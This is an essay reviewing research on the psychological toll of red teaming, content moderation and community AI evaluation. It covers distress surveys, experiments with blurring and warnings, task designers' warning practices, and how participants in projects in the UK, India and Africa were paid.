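Repeated exposure to other people's suffering is the best-documented danger. People who face it throughout their working days can develop symptoms like those of PTSD, such as constant alertness and intrusive memories. Psychologists call this secondary traumatic stress. In a related condition, vicarious trauma, a person's view of the world also changes, and they may come to believe that most people can't be trusted. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, point out that under the standard American diagnostic manual, images on a screen can count as a cause of PTSD if the person saw them for work.

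Moral injury is the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness, or fail to prevent something that goes against their deepest moral beliefs. A moderator might feel it after deleting a video of a beating without being able to help the victim. A red teamer might feel it after getting a chatbot to write something cruel, even if nobody else reads the answer.

Red teamers may also have to think like people they would despise. To learn what a racist user could get from a model, they may need to study and imitate how racists write. Such roles can be a strain for actors too. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes actors who played depressed or seriously ill patients for medical trainees and began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives.

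All of this takes emotional labour. A rater who is upset by a message still has to score it by the guidelines and open the next one. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) also count the strain of dealing with managers and meeting quotas for speed or accuracy as emotional labour. Emotional labour can exhaust people without making them ill, so a task may have exhausted its participants even if their results on a PTSD questionnaire are good.

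Deciding whether disturbing images are acceptable doesn't seem to add to the harm of looking at them. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) reports three experiments. In one, people who only looked at the images ended up in a worse mood than people who also made decisions about them. The other two found either no difference or fewer intrusions among the people who decided. The experiments used images and short sessions, and no participant had to play a malicious role.

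### Red teaming compared with content moderation

Unlike moderators, who deal with harmful material that other people have made, red teamers help to create it. They take on the role of a malicious user, imagine what harm such a user could do, get the model to produce the output, document it and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labour, and argue that helping to create distressing material can hurt people in ways that seeing it does not.

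Red teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. Two people who had done red teaming also wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 about its "deep emotional toll". These accounts show that the work has hurt some people, but not how many, since people who felt fine have less reason to write to a newspaper.

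The rest of the argument relies on analogy. Several studies found that US veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety, which researchers link to their active part in the killing. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to show that the victim need not be real. Participants gave a computer-generated learner electric shocks of rising voltage for wrong answers. They knew she didn't exist but still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

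The text condition is the closest of these to red teaming a chatbot, and it produced a weaker reaction than the full simulation. The experiment also measured stress during a session, which is very different from nightmares months later. The comparison with soldiers is even looser, because a veteran who killed someone knows that a real person died. These analogies justify looking for lasting harm in red teamers, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

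In an early red teaming project, however, Anthropic gave participants several measures of wellbeing and found that they mostly felt positive about the tasks. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge this result and contrast it with the interviews. Both findings could be right, since many people may enjoy trying to outwit a model for an afternoon, while those who do it for months, or whose attacks involve subjects close to their own lives, may be harmed. A questionnaire about the task would also miss symptoms that appear later.

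### What surveys of moderators found

Spence and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large surveys of moderators' mental health, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 who started, 188 completed a ten-question scale, scored from 0 to 40, that measured their psychological distress over the past week.

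Pendse and colleagues later quoted the result in a misleading way, writing that 93.1% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress. The original paper reports 34.6%. It found that 6.9% scored in the healthy range, and the 93.1% is everyone else, including people with low or mild scores. About 53% scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, so roughly 40% were outside the healthy range but below that threshold.

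An open survey like this one tends to attract people who are suffering, and its response rate is unknown. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) therefore repeated the survey inside one international company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Of the company's roughly 200 moderators, 160 replied.

| Result | Open survey | One company |
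|---|---|---|
| Moderators who completed the distress scale | 188 | 160 |
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing, on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was lower in the second survey, although a quarter of moderators with moderate to severe distress is still a lot. The difference suggests that the first survey did attract people who were struggling. But the company's moderators were also younger, more often male, mostly in Asia and newer to the job. Their employer's staff sent them the link, which may have made some of them cautious despite the promise of anonymity.

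Both surveys also found that distress rose with exposure. In the company survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month. Neither survey followed people over time, so neither can rule out that distressed moderators notice or remember more of what upsets them. Both surveys also lacked a comparison group of people doing similar work without seeing distressing content.

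If frequency of exposure matters as much as the surveys suggest, most people who do a single evaluation task face less risk than a moderator does. A community evaluator may rate ten posts in an hour and never return, while a moderator may review up to a thousand items in a shift. Moderators in the open survey had been in the job for more than four years on average.

Some of the differences between participants and moderators make the participants' position worse, though. Moderators know what the job involves, and people who can't bear it have often left. Those who stay may have colleagues to talk to and a counsellor at work. A crowdworker opens a task alone, perhaps without knowing what is in it. Organisers of community evaluation may also have chosen participants because the material attacks people like them. An organiser can't predict from an average score for moderators whether one message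 will bring back a particular participant's memory of an assault.

### How task designers decide whether to warn people

Whether participants are prepared depends largely on the task designer, who writes the task and decides what to tell them. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, whose tasks involved hate speech, stereotypes, harassment or violence. The paper opens with a composite story, based on documented cases, in which a worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide hotline. The worker finishes the task, can't sleep for days and writes to say that they would have declined it if warned.

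The designers mostly judged risk by intuition. One assumed that crowdworkers had become hardened to such content by using the internet. Another reviewed the material with a research team to agree on how much was acceptable. A third gave a warning if the share of negative items seemed high enough. The designers rarely asked workers where the limit should be.

Their warnings varied just as much. One data analyst thought an accurate task description was enough. Another designer listed keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups". Some wrote that material "might be sensitive or controversial" without saying what it was, while others named the content or even the feelings it could provoke, such as fear and depression. Several let people leave partway through. One told workers that quitting would not count against them but that anyone who quit early would lose the pay, which is a weak right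 to withdraw for someone who needs the money.

Designers often learned about harm only by chance. One was startled when a worker said that the content had given him PTSD. Another had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerate when invited to complain. On one platform, the people most likely to have been upset, those who left a task early, never saw the feedback form. A designer worked around a similar problem by adding a pop-up that asked for comments when someone tried to leave.

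Many designers thought a clear warning would damage the data. Some feared priming, where a warning about bias could lead participants to see bias they would otherwise have missed. Others feared that sensitive people would drop out and leave an unrepresentative group, or that screening would slow the project. One designer chose not to limit a task to workers who had opted in to sensitive content, because the study needed people who would react strongly, and their distress was close to what the designer wanted to measure.

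Other designers thought that warnings improved the data. One noticed that workers who received no proper warning gave short, vague answers, perhaps to avoid reliving something. Others said that honest descriptions earned them a good reputation and attracted careful workers. Qian and colleagues recorded designers' beliefs but did not test which designers were right. A designer could easily test this by giving the warning to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups' answers and dropout rates.

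Few designers expected any consequences for giving no warning. One said their company had guidelines on informing workers but would not discipline anyone for ignoring them. Only one described a department that checked every task before it went out. The university designers had gone through ethics review, but all said their boards had declared the work exempt from the stricter rules on human subjects.

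### Experiments on blurring, greyscale and warnings

Warnings let people avoid the material, and platforms have tried to make it less shocking for those who go ahead. Meta, for example, lets its moderators blur pictures or remove the colour.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested two ways of altering images with working moderators at Google, who reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Das and colleagues paid crowdworkers to sort nine images each into safe, sexual or violent, using one of six designs. Some designs kept the blur fixed, while others let workers reveal parts of a picture by clicking or hovering, or adjust the blur with a slider.

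McDonough belongs to a group at Flinders University in Australia that has run several experiments with a simulated moderation job. Participants decide whether 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, break a platform's rules. They then read unrelated articles for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images comes back to mind. The group has used this method to test fixed blur and greyscale, as well as advice from guides for journalists to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen.

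| Protection | Participants | Effect on wellbeing | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan) | 76 moderators | Positive mood rose; negative mood unchanged | Moderators still caught the most violent images |
| Blur (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan) | 37 moderators | Positive mood fell; negative mood unchanged | Lower, as cited by Das and colleagues |
| Strong fixed blur (Das and colleagues) | A few dozen crowdworkers | 19% expected such work to drain them, against 40% with no blur | 27 percentage points lower |
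| Blur lifted by hovering (Das and colleagues) | A few dozen crowdworkers | 18% expected such work to drain them | Unchanged |
| Fixed blur or greyscale, assigned at random (Flinders) | 309 crowdworkers | No difference in mood, anxiety or intrusions | About the same |
| Fixed blur or greyscale, chosen by the participant (Flinders) | 365 crowdworkers | No benefit; intrusions slightly more distressing | About the same |
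| Imaginary bulletproof glass (McDonough and colleagues) | 202 crowdworkers | No difference in mood, anxiety or number of intrusions | Not reported |

Fixed blur made people much less accurate in one experiment, and in the largest ones it didn't make them feel any better. The Flinders participants who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the details, which may be why the blur gave so little relief. Greyscale had better results with Google's moderators, but they all saw the ordinary images first and may have expected the grey ones to be easier. The Flinders group found no benefit when it assigned greyscale at random.

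A blur that people can lift themselves looks more promising, because it kept accuracy intact and significantly reduced expected exhaustion. But the benefit depends on the design. When workers had to click to reveal each part of a picture, 51% expected to feel drained, a larger share than with no blur. The evidence is also thin. Das and colleagues asked people who had just sorted nine images to predict how they would feel if this were their job. They found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt or in negative mood.

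Participants' opinions were a poor guide to the effects of altering the images. When the Flinders group let people choose, 70% preferred to see the images unaltered, and half of those said they wanted to be accurate. Yet all groups, including those who saw altered images, identified nearly all of the 14 clearest violations. People who had chosen blur or greyscale often said it had softened the impact, although their mood and anxiety had worsened as much as everyone else's. Their intrusions were also more distressing, but they may have been more sensitive to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the altered images caused the extra distress.

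Imagining the bulletproof glass made little difference. Anxiety rose in both groups from about 9 to about 14 on a scale from 6 to 24. Participants who imagined the glass rated their intrusions as less vivid, intrusive and unwanted, but the groups did not differ significantly on five other ratings, including distress. McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators, partly because it could give them a false sense of safety.

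Warning screens are also disappointing as emotional protection. *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) examined the blurred covers that Instagram puts over sensitive pictures. Across three studies, the covers made people anxious beforehand and did not soften their reaction to the pictures. Adding advice on what to do may help. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress*, participants learned to distract themselves or to think about a picture differently, and screens that reminded them of these techniques reduced their distress.

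Warnings are still worth giving. People who read a warning and decline the task avoid the harm completely, but experiments that measure reactions to the content leave them out. A warning also gives participants information they need to consent. However, it does not make a dangerous task safe for those who accept it.

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures, but red teamers and raters often work with text, which becomes unreadable when blurred. One approach for hate speech replaces the targeted group with a fictional character, and in testing it significantly reduced readers' distress. This might suit general moderation, but it would defeat the purpose of a community evaluation, in which participants recognise an insult because they know whom it is aimed at.

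### A design that asks for painful experience

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, deliberately bring participants closer to the material. They thought that people who rate hate speech quickly, by applying a definition, may set aside the experience that would help them to recognise it. In a preliminary study, they recruited 104 people in the US and Canada through Prolific and asked 60 of them to go through these steps:

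1. The participant describes their connection to a topic (immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality) and reads a short invented story about a public dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrates a minority religious holiday.
2. A chatbot asks a handful of questions that lead from the story towards the participant's own life. Its instructions list seven areas to explore, including race, class, disability and sexuality, and tell it never to name them.
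3. A language model turns the conversation into a first-person account, which the participant reviews and can reopen later.
4. The participant rates ten ambiguous posts for harm and explains each rating in at least 50 words.
5. The participant sees how others rated some of the same posts, and writes about what in their own background led them to a different reading.

The other 44 people skipped the story, the conversation and the written account. They gave the posts an average harm score of 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.12 from those who had talked to the chatbot. The conversation group also chose "clearly harmful" more often (17.3% of ratings against 9.5%) and disagreed more with each other. Munir and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives a post the same label and about 2.32 bits when all five labels are equally common. The average was 2.05 bits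 with the conversation and 1.88 without it. The researchers count the extra disagreement as a success because they wanted to capture the range of ways people read a post.

Participants' reasons also changed. In a sample of 240 explanations, 50.8% of those from the conversation group drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 20.8% in the other group. The study was small and used posts written to divide opinion, and Munir and colleagues say the effects on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

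The method places an emotional burden on participants, several of whom told the chatbot about discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the study to impose this burden, and say that anyone who uses the method at scale should treat emotional labour as a burden on workers. They paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, and the rate was the same whether participants were recalling discrimination or reading instructions. The median session took 51.4 minutes with the conversation and 43.8 without it, so at those rates the extra 7.6 minutes were worth roughly $1.90 to $2.50.

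An ethics board approved the study. Participants gave informed consent, knew they would see potentially offensive content and could withdraw at any time. The chatbot stopped after five answers and closed the conversation gently. The team removed Prolific IDs from the data and checks the accounts for identifying details before releasing them.

Munir and colleagues also say that the chatbot did not press people who gave thin answers on sensitive subjects. This is hard to reconcile with its general rule, which was to stay on the subject after any answer of fewer than 12 words and ask for a concrete memory. A short answer can be a polite refusal, and a chatbot that follows the rule strictly would not recognise it as one.

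The main results include no measure of distress, so they can't show whether the safeguards worked. They also can't show whether the painful part was necessary, because the comparison group had no conversation, and some of the effect might come from spending ten minutes thinking about the topic. A third group that discussed the bakery boycott without personal questions would help settle this. The Belmont principle of beneficence, which limits risks to those the research needs, is a strong reason to run that comparison before anyone adopts the method widely.

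The conversation had its largest effects on people whom the team had not recruited for relevant experience. With the conversation, 48.3% of this group's sampled explanations mentioned some aspect of lived experience, compared with 10% without it. The recruitment form had often not asked about that aspect. A recruitment form therefore can't identify everyone who might find such a task painful, so organisers need to warn all participants and let them opt out.

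### Which protections have evidence behind them

Experiments give some support to adjustable blurring for pictures and to warnings that come with a coping technique. The best evidence on changes to the working environment comes from the surveys. Spence and colleagues found less distress among moderators who could talk to supportive colleagues and who heard how their work helped users, and more among those who felt bad about taking breaks. Once the analysis included these factors, exposure was no longer significantly linked to distress. They conclude that good working conditions can protect people, which is plausible, but distress can also make someone withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about taking a break.

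Counselling has had mixed results. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about its confidentiality were worse off on every measure. Any service for participants should therefore be independent of whoever pays them or rates their work. Other kinds of support have sometimes failed. McDonough and colleagues describe an experiment in which moderators looked at baby animals during their breaks and became more stressed, and a three-month resilience programme after which burnout had not improved.

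Most of the protections proposed specifically for red teamers have no such tests behind them. Pendse and colleagues borrow them from other professions:

- From actors, they take debriefing, in which people talk about how a role made them feel, and "de-roling", in which they deliberately step out of it. A red teamer could use a separate computer profile for the malicious role and close it at the end of the day.
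- From social workers, they take a varied caseload, so that nobody spends months on a single kind of harm.
- From conflict photographers, they take personal plans for noticing early signs of stress, such as drinking more or sleeping badly, and staff who understand the work well enough to spot them. Imaginary bulletproof glass comes from the same field.
- From actors' unions, they take the idea of a professional body that could bargain for paid debriefing time and health insurance. They note that confidentiality agreements may cover a model's weaknesses without covering how people felt, which would let red teamers from different companies talk to each other.

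They also suggest that red teamers think of their work as bearing witness to harm on behalf of the people it would affect. The survey finding about feedback gives this a little indirect support, but the moderators in that survey had heard about real effects on users. A developer can give red teamers the same kind of feedback by telling them which faults it fixed because of their work.

The failure of the bulletproof glass shows that a technique's popularity in another profession is not enough evidence that it works. Paid debriefing is still reasonable to offer in the meantime, since it costs little and gives people a chance to say that a task has gone too far. It should not be a reason to approve a task that would otherwise be too harmful. A company with a large red team could test debriefing by introducing it first for a randomly chosen half of the team, then asking everyone about sleep,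 guilt and intrusions a few months later.

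## Field reports from community evaluation projects

Most community evaluation is much milder than red teaming. A typical participant spends an hour or two looking at pictures or chatbot answers and explaining what is wrong with them. Several organisers have published detailed accounts of how they found participants, what they paid them and what they did with their feedback.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest field reports. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and one of them, Samantha Dalal, also co-wrote the invented story of Thuy. They wanted to find out whether software could check large numbers of AI-generated images against standards set by the people whose culture the images show.

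### From workshop to rubric

The team worked with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Some of the researchers belonged to these communities and helped choose two objects to test for each. Participants had no say in the choice. The British participants discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Kerala groups discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. The Tamil Nadu groups discussed Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the mridangam, a drum.

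In the UK, the team recruited through two email lists and asked each person to bring a partner they trusted, usually a sighted friend or relative, who could describe details of the pictures. Ten blind or low-vision people took part, one of them as a friend's partner. In India, the researchers posted a screening survey on their own X and WhatsApp networks and recruited 17 people, all of whom had to speak English. The four who discussed Pallanguzhi, a traditional game, were all between 18 and 34, though older people may remember more versions of it.

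The workshops took place online between December 2024 and April 2025. The facilitator showed AI-generated images one at a time, with some real photographs mixed in for the British participants. Participants had to say whether a media company could show each image to its users or should never show it, and why. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five and could also answer that an image needed improvement. At the end, everyone helped list what a picture must get right.

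Several choices made the work less tiring and unpleasant for participants. The researchers generated all the images beforehand, so nobody had to watch a model produce something offensive live. They sorted the images by the kind of mistake and showed a few of each kind, so participants didn't have to keep repeating the same complaint. When the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 produced pictures of food and buildings for "Chundan Vallam", a type of boat from Kerala, the team gave it longer prompts that another generator, DALL·E 3, had produced automatically. This spared participants from Kerala from having to point out that the pictures didn't show boats. For the British workshops, a blind researcher designed a template for describing the images in words, and the facilitator offered breaks.

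The team then turned the discussions into a rubric for each object, a list of yes-or-no criteria. An image passes only if it meets all of them. The rubric for a guide cane has seven:

- The cane is not deformed.
- The handle is not curved.
- The cane is shaped like a long stick, about five feet.
- Its body has white sections.
- It has a tip at the bottom.
- It is not a wooden walking stick.
- It has no decorative stripes like a candy cane.

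The last two come from a complaint researchers might not have expected. Participants disliked pictures that confused the guide cane with a walking stick, because most people who use walking sticks are sighted and the mix-up erases part of blind people's lives.

### Lost disagreements

Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop images. Some accepted a cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so the team left tape out of the rubric. The team also left out other heavily contested features and those that participants thought less essential. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this can reproduce the dominant view within a community. With groups this small, objections from one or two people can also be enough to drop a criterion.

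Even a preference that participants agreed on could be left out of the rubric. Braille notetakers have either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, and blind participants consistently preferred pictures of the braille version, partly because it supports their campaigns for public investment in accessible technology. The paper presents this as a good example of a choice that only the community can make. But the rubric accepts both keyboards, so a model that never draws the preferred one would lose no marks.

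The finished rubrics agreed with the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images. This is a weak test because the team had used the same judgements to write the rubrics. The rubrics were also stricter than the participants in India, who would have shown half of the saree images, including those that needed improvement, while only 31% passed the rubric.

The workshops clearly added knowledge, though. When the team asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write rubrics, the one for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The one for the mridangam left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. The saree rubric was much better. The researchers suggest that developers could first show a machine-written rubric to a few community members, and hold full workshops only if those members find serious faults.

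### Automated scoring

A reliable automatic judge would spare communities a lot of work, since it could score any number of images after a few hours of community discussion. The researchers tested GPT-4o as a judge on 300 new images from five image generators, 50 for each object. A researcher and GPT-4o each scored every image by the rubric, and their verdicts matched on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object.

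Most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected everything without looking would also have agreed with the researcher most of the time. The last column below gives that judge's score, calculated from the share of images that the researcher passed.

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
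| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only case where GPT-4o did better than a judge that rejects every image. Such a judge can't find good pictures, but GPT-4o wasn't much help with that either. It passed about ten of the 50 notetaker images, and the researcher had passed only two or three of those ten, so a developer who used it as a filter would mostly show people images of the wrong device.

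GPT-4o was good at judging obvious features and bad at judging shapes and materials. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells. Many of the criteria it got wrong were ones that participants cared about most. Newer models may do much better. The team also used GPT-4o unmodified and didn't reword any criteria to suit it. The researcher who had led the writing of each rubric did the human scoring, so the figures don't show whether GPT-4o agrees with blind people or with residents of Kerala. If the test is repeated, community members should do that scoring.

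### What participants got back

The British participants received £75 for a session of 45 to 90 minutes, which is at least £50 an hour. The Indian participants received a 500-rupee Amazon voucher, then worth less than £5, for two hours. The British payment was more than 15 times as large for a shorter session, and lower prices in India account for only part of the gap. But 250 rupees an hour is well above Indian minimum wages, so a review board that asked only whether the pay was fair by local standards might see no problem. The two groups supplied the same kind of knowledge to the same project, so the difference at least needs an explanation.

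Johnson and colleagues warn that evaluation of this kind "may not yield immediate or tangible benefits" for a community, such as better images from the models people use. They want organisers to say clearly what will happen to the results and what participants can expect. Their own script for the Indian workshops falls short of this, because it told participants that "the insights are used to improve generated visuals", but the paper reports no change to any image generator. The British script said only that the researchers wanted to learn from the participants' expertise.

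The team classes its workshops as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation, and says that such short projects risk exploiting participants if researchers misuse the results or pay too little. By that standard, the British workshops look fair, but the Indian ones are harder to defend because participants got much less money and may have expected better pictures.

### Longer contracts and a review board

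Two other projects gave community organisations a larger role. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers signed contracts with three non-profit disability organisations. One represents blind and low-vision people, and the other two represent people with dwarfism, one in the Global North and one in the Global South. Over three to four months, each organisation received financial support and compiled a library of 400 annotated images. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes how the same collaboration also let communities draw up their own data licences.

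This goes further than a workshop, because the organisations chose the images instead of reacting to someone else's. A contract can also pay for staff time and meetings that individual vouchers would not cover. But it doesn't guarantee that the organisation's members get paid. Each organisation had a project lead who "volunteered" to run the work and mobilise members. If that means the leads were unpaid, they may have earned the least despite doing the most work. The contracts also called for the organisations to release their libraries openly, so other developers can use them for free.

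*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) studied speech recognition, the technology behind voice assistants such as Siri. It analysed answers from 215 people in four parts of the United States, including Black speakers in Atlanta and Native American speakers in Tucson. The researchers wrote the questions, and the Seattle Black Community Advisory Board then commented on their wording, their likely impact and whether the project served the board's own goals. This kind of review can stop a bad question before participants have to answer it, but it is not clear that a Black community board in Seattle can represent Navajo and Yaqui speakers in Arizona.

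Participants described their own experience and did not have to judge new output. Over half (53.5%) said the technology did not account for their culture or ethnicity, and 82.8% coped by repeating themselves. One said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," and another put on a "white voice" to get a quick answer from Siri.

Even so, 75.5% were willing to give voice samples to improve the technology, and only 6.6% refused. An Atlanta participant who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by the technology was happy to help, but added, "I feel I should be compensated." A company could easily misread such willingness as an offer of free data. The survey measured willingness in principle, and people might answer differently once they knew who would own the recordings. Respondents had also already agreed to take part in a study, so they may be more willing to help than others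 in their communities.

The table compares these projects with Samiksha, the Indian test of health chatbots.

| Project | Who set the questions | Payment | What participants judged or described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural objects (Johnson and colleagues) | Researchers; participants supplied the criteria | £75 in the UK; 500 rupees in India | Pictures of six objects | Six rubrics; no reported change to a model |
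| Disability image libraries (*Community Scorers*) | Three organisations chose and annotated the images | Contract with each organisation | 400 images per organisation | Annotated libraries for open release |
| Speech recognition (Liang and Wassink) | Researchers, with a review by a community board | None mentioned in the main text | Their own experience of voice technology | Survey findings; no reported change to a system |
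| Samiksha (Hamna and colleagues) | Civil-society organisations and community members helped | 20 rupees per rating | Chatbot answers about health | A benchmark for health chatbots |

Developers could use any of these results to improve their products, but they are not obliged to. Even Microsoft's researchers, who are closer to a product than most, could promise only the rubrics.

### Organisers as witnesses

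The people who ran these projects also wrote the reports. They can report their own procedures reliably, including what they paid, which images they showed and how they wrote a rubric. When they publish a full script, as Johnson and colleagues did, readers can compare what participants heard with what happened. A single case is also enough to prove that something can be done, such as having blind people judge pictures.

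Field reports are much weaker evidence of how participants felt. Johnson and colleagues regularly asked for feedback during the workshops, but someone who has just received £75 may not want to tell the facilitator that the session was dull or insulting. The reports leave out people who ignored the invitation. They also leave out projects that fell apart before anyone wrote a paper, so the published cases make the field look more successful than it is. Most reports come out too soon to show whether a model improved. An outsider could fill some of these gaps cheaply by calling the participants a year later and asking what they remember being promised.

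### Payment in four African communities

Farao, van Riel and colleagues (2026) also write about their own projects in *I Participate, Therefore We Benefit*, but concentrate on what went wrong. The nine researchers, all from one lab at the University of Cape Town, have worked in three low-income communities in South Africa and one in Ghana. Their projects were on topics such as maternal health and community radio rather than AI evaluation, but anyone who pays poor people to attend workshops will meet the same difficulties.

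They begin by separating four terms that researchers often mix up.

| Term | What the money is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Persuading people to take part | Prizes in the Basque chatbot contest |
| Compensation | Time, labour or inconvenience | The 500-rupee voucher for a two-hour workshop |
| Reimbursement | Costs people have because they take part | Bus fares |
| Honorarium | A token of thanks for expertise that someone volunteers | A small fee for a community elder's advice |

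The difference matters most when a single payment has to cover both participants' time and their expenses. In a maternal health project, participants received 100 rand (about $7) as an honorarium and another 50 rand for transport. If a mother spent 70 rand on childcare, she would keep 30 rand of her honorarium, while a childless neighbour at the same session would keep all 100.

At workshops in Ocean View, a Cape Town township to which the apartheid government had forcibly moved people, women kept leaving early and looked stressed. The researcher learned that they were spending much of their payment on childcare, and added a separate childcare stipend. Some other participants called this unfair, because they had arranged for relatives to help and got nothing for it. Others helped by passing the babies around and taking turns to keep them busy. Then one woman privately asked for the stipend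 so that she could pay a family member who was looking after her children.

Farao and colleagues conclude that organisers should provide free professional childcare at every workshop and budget for it in the grant from the start. This would settle the argument about who deserves a stipend, although a mother who would rather leave her child with her sister than with a stranger might still prefer the money.

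Small sums can matter a lot to participants. The paper gives a monthly income of 1,250 rand for Ga-Dikgale, one of the rural communities, so the 100 rand for one session is 8% of a month's income. In Sweetwaters, another of the communities, a researcher fell ill and postponed a workshop, and one participant asked, "What must I do now because I expected the money?" Another time, someone wanted a workshop moved forward because they needed the money for basic necessities.

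Such dependence makes it hard to say no, even when nobody applies pressure. But cutting the pay would only leave people poorer. Farao and colleagues propose paying people for the time they have set aside, even if the workshop doesn't go ahead, and keeping a reserve in the budget for this.

### Compensation as a relationship

Farao and colleagues base their argument about payment on Ubuntu, the southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". In an ordinary contract, a researcher buys an hour of someone's time and may feel cheated if the answers are short. Farao and colleagues admit they wondered, after some very brief interviews, whether certain people had come only for the money. They now think a researcher in that position should ask what made the conversation uncomfortable, and that payment should recognise a person's presence and worth rather than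 the quality of the data.

A contract could include some of the same protections without drawing on Ubuntu. Musicians' contracts, for example, often require payment when a venue cancels. Ubuntu adds more to decisions about what happens before and after the work. Farao and colleagues want communities to help decide the form of payment at the start, and researchers to agree on how they will stay in touch when the project ends. They also want grants to include money for projects that the community chooses, and ethics boards to include community elders. Authors would have to publish how they set the payment, who took part in the decision and how the community benefited.

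Two of their projects tried to work this way. In Ocean View, researchers paid 120 rand for each interview with staff at a youth organisation, then joined a mostly volunteer team producing a community radio programme. Hourly pay no longer made sense to them, so they volunteered too. In Ghana, the team planned to spend nearly two months in a community of more than 2,000 people and couldn't afford to pay everyone it wanted to interview. After talking to local leaders, the researchers taught reading and mathematics at an understaffed school instead.

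Both solutions are generous, but less equal than they sound. Farao and colleagues recognise that the radio project would bring them publications, degrees and better careers. A volunteer who hopes for a good local programme is in a very different position from one who is also earning a doctorate.

The school in Ghana shows how a communal benefit can miss the people who did the work. A parent whose child got extra lessons gained something, but a childless person who gave a two-hour interview may have gained nothing. The researchers suggest that a project could put the money for 50 interviews into a library book fund. At 100 rand each, that would buy 5,000 rand of books, but it would not help an interviewee who needs to buy food that evening. For shorter studies, they recommend combining individual payments with a community fund, which is a better approach.

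Somebody also has to run the fund, and community leaders may not represent their members. Farao and colleagues cite research on African carbon markets in which a local leader sometimes controlled a community's money with little oversight. They say communities should design the fund openly and hold its managers to account. This is sensible but takes time, and a visiting research team may not know whose views it is missing.

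The hardest objection is that people may simply want cash. Farao and colleagues ask what right researchers would have to insist on a community data server if someone asked for money. They also worry that paying cash and leaving will deepen people's dependence on research, and they offer no rule for choosing between the two. In their own stories, participants who ask for something usually ask for money, a job or help with childcare. That is a good reason to pay each person properly first and treat a community fund as an addition. It is also a reason to be wary of their suggestion to call the payment an honorarium for "Cultural and Experiential Expertise". The name sounds more respectful, but they define an honorarium as only a token.

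This account comes only from the researchers, who reconstructed it from their own journals and ten weekly discussions. The woman who wanted to pay her relative might describe the stipend very differently. The researchers say future work should ask participants whether the Ubuntu principles really give them more dignity.

### Intermediaries

Whoever recruits participants largely decides whose views count as the community's. In Ocean View, researchers asked a community liaison to find new participants for the second phase of a project, but the liaison recruited the same people again, explaining that they were the ones with time to come, many of them because they had no job.

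Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined recruitment in 37 AI projects that involved outside participants, and interviewed five researchers who had done such work. Most projects found people through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and the researchers usually made the first contact. Many reports left out important details about recruitment.

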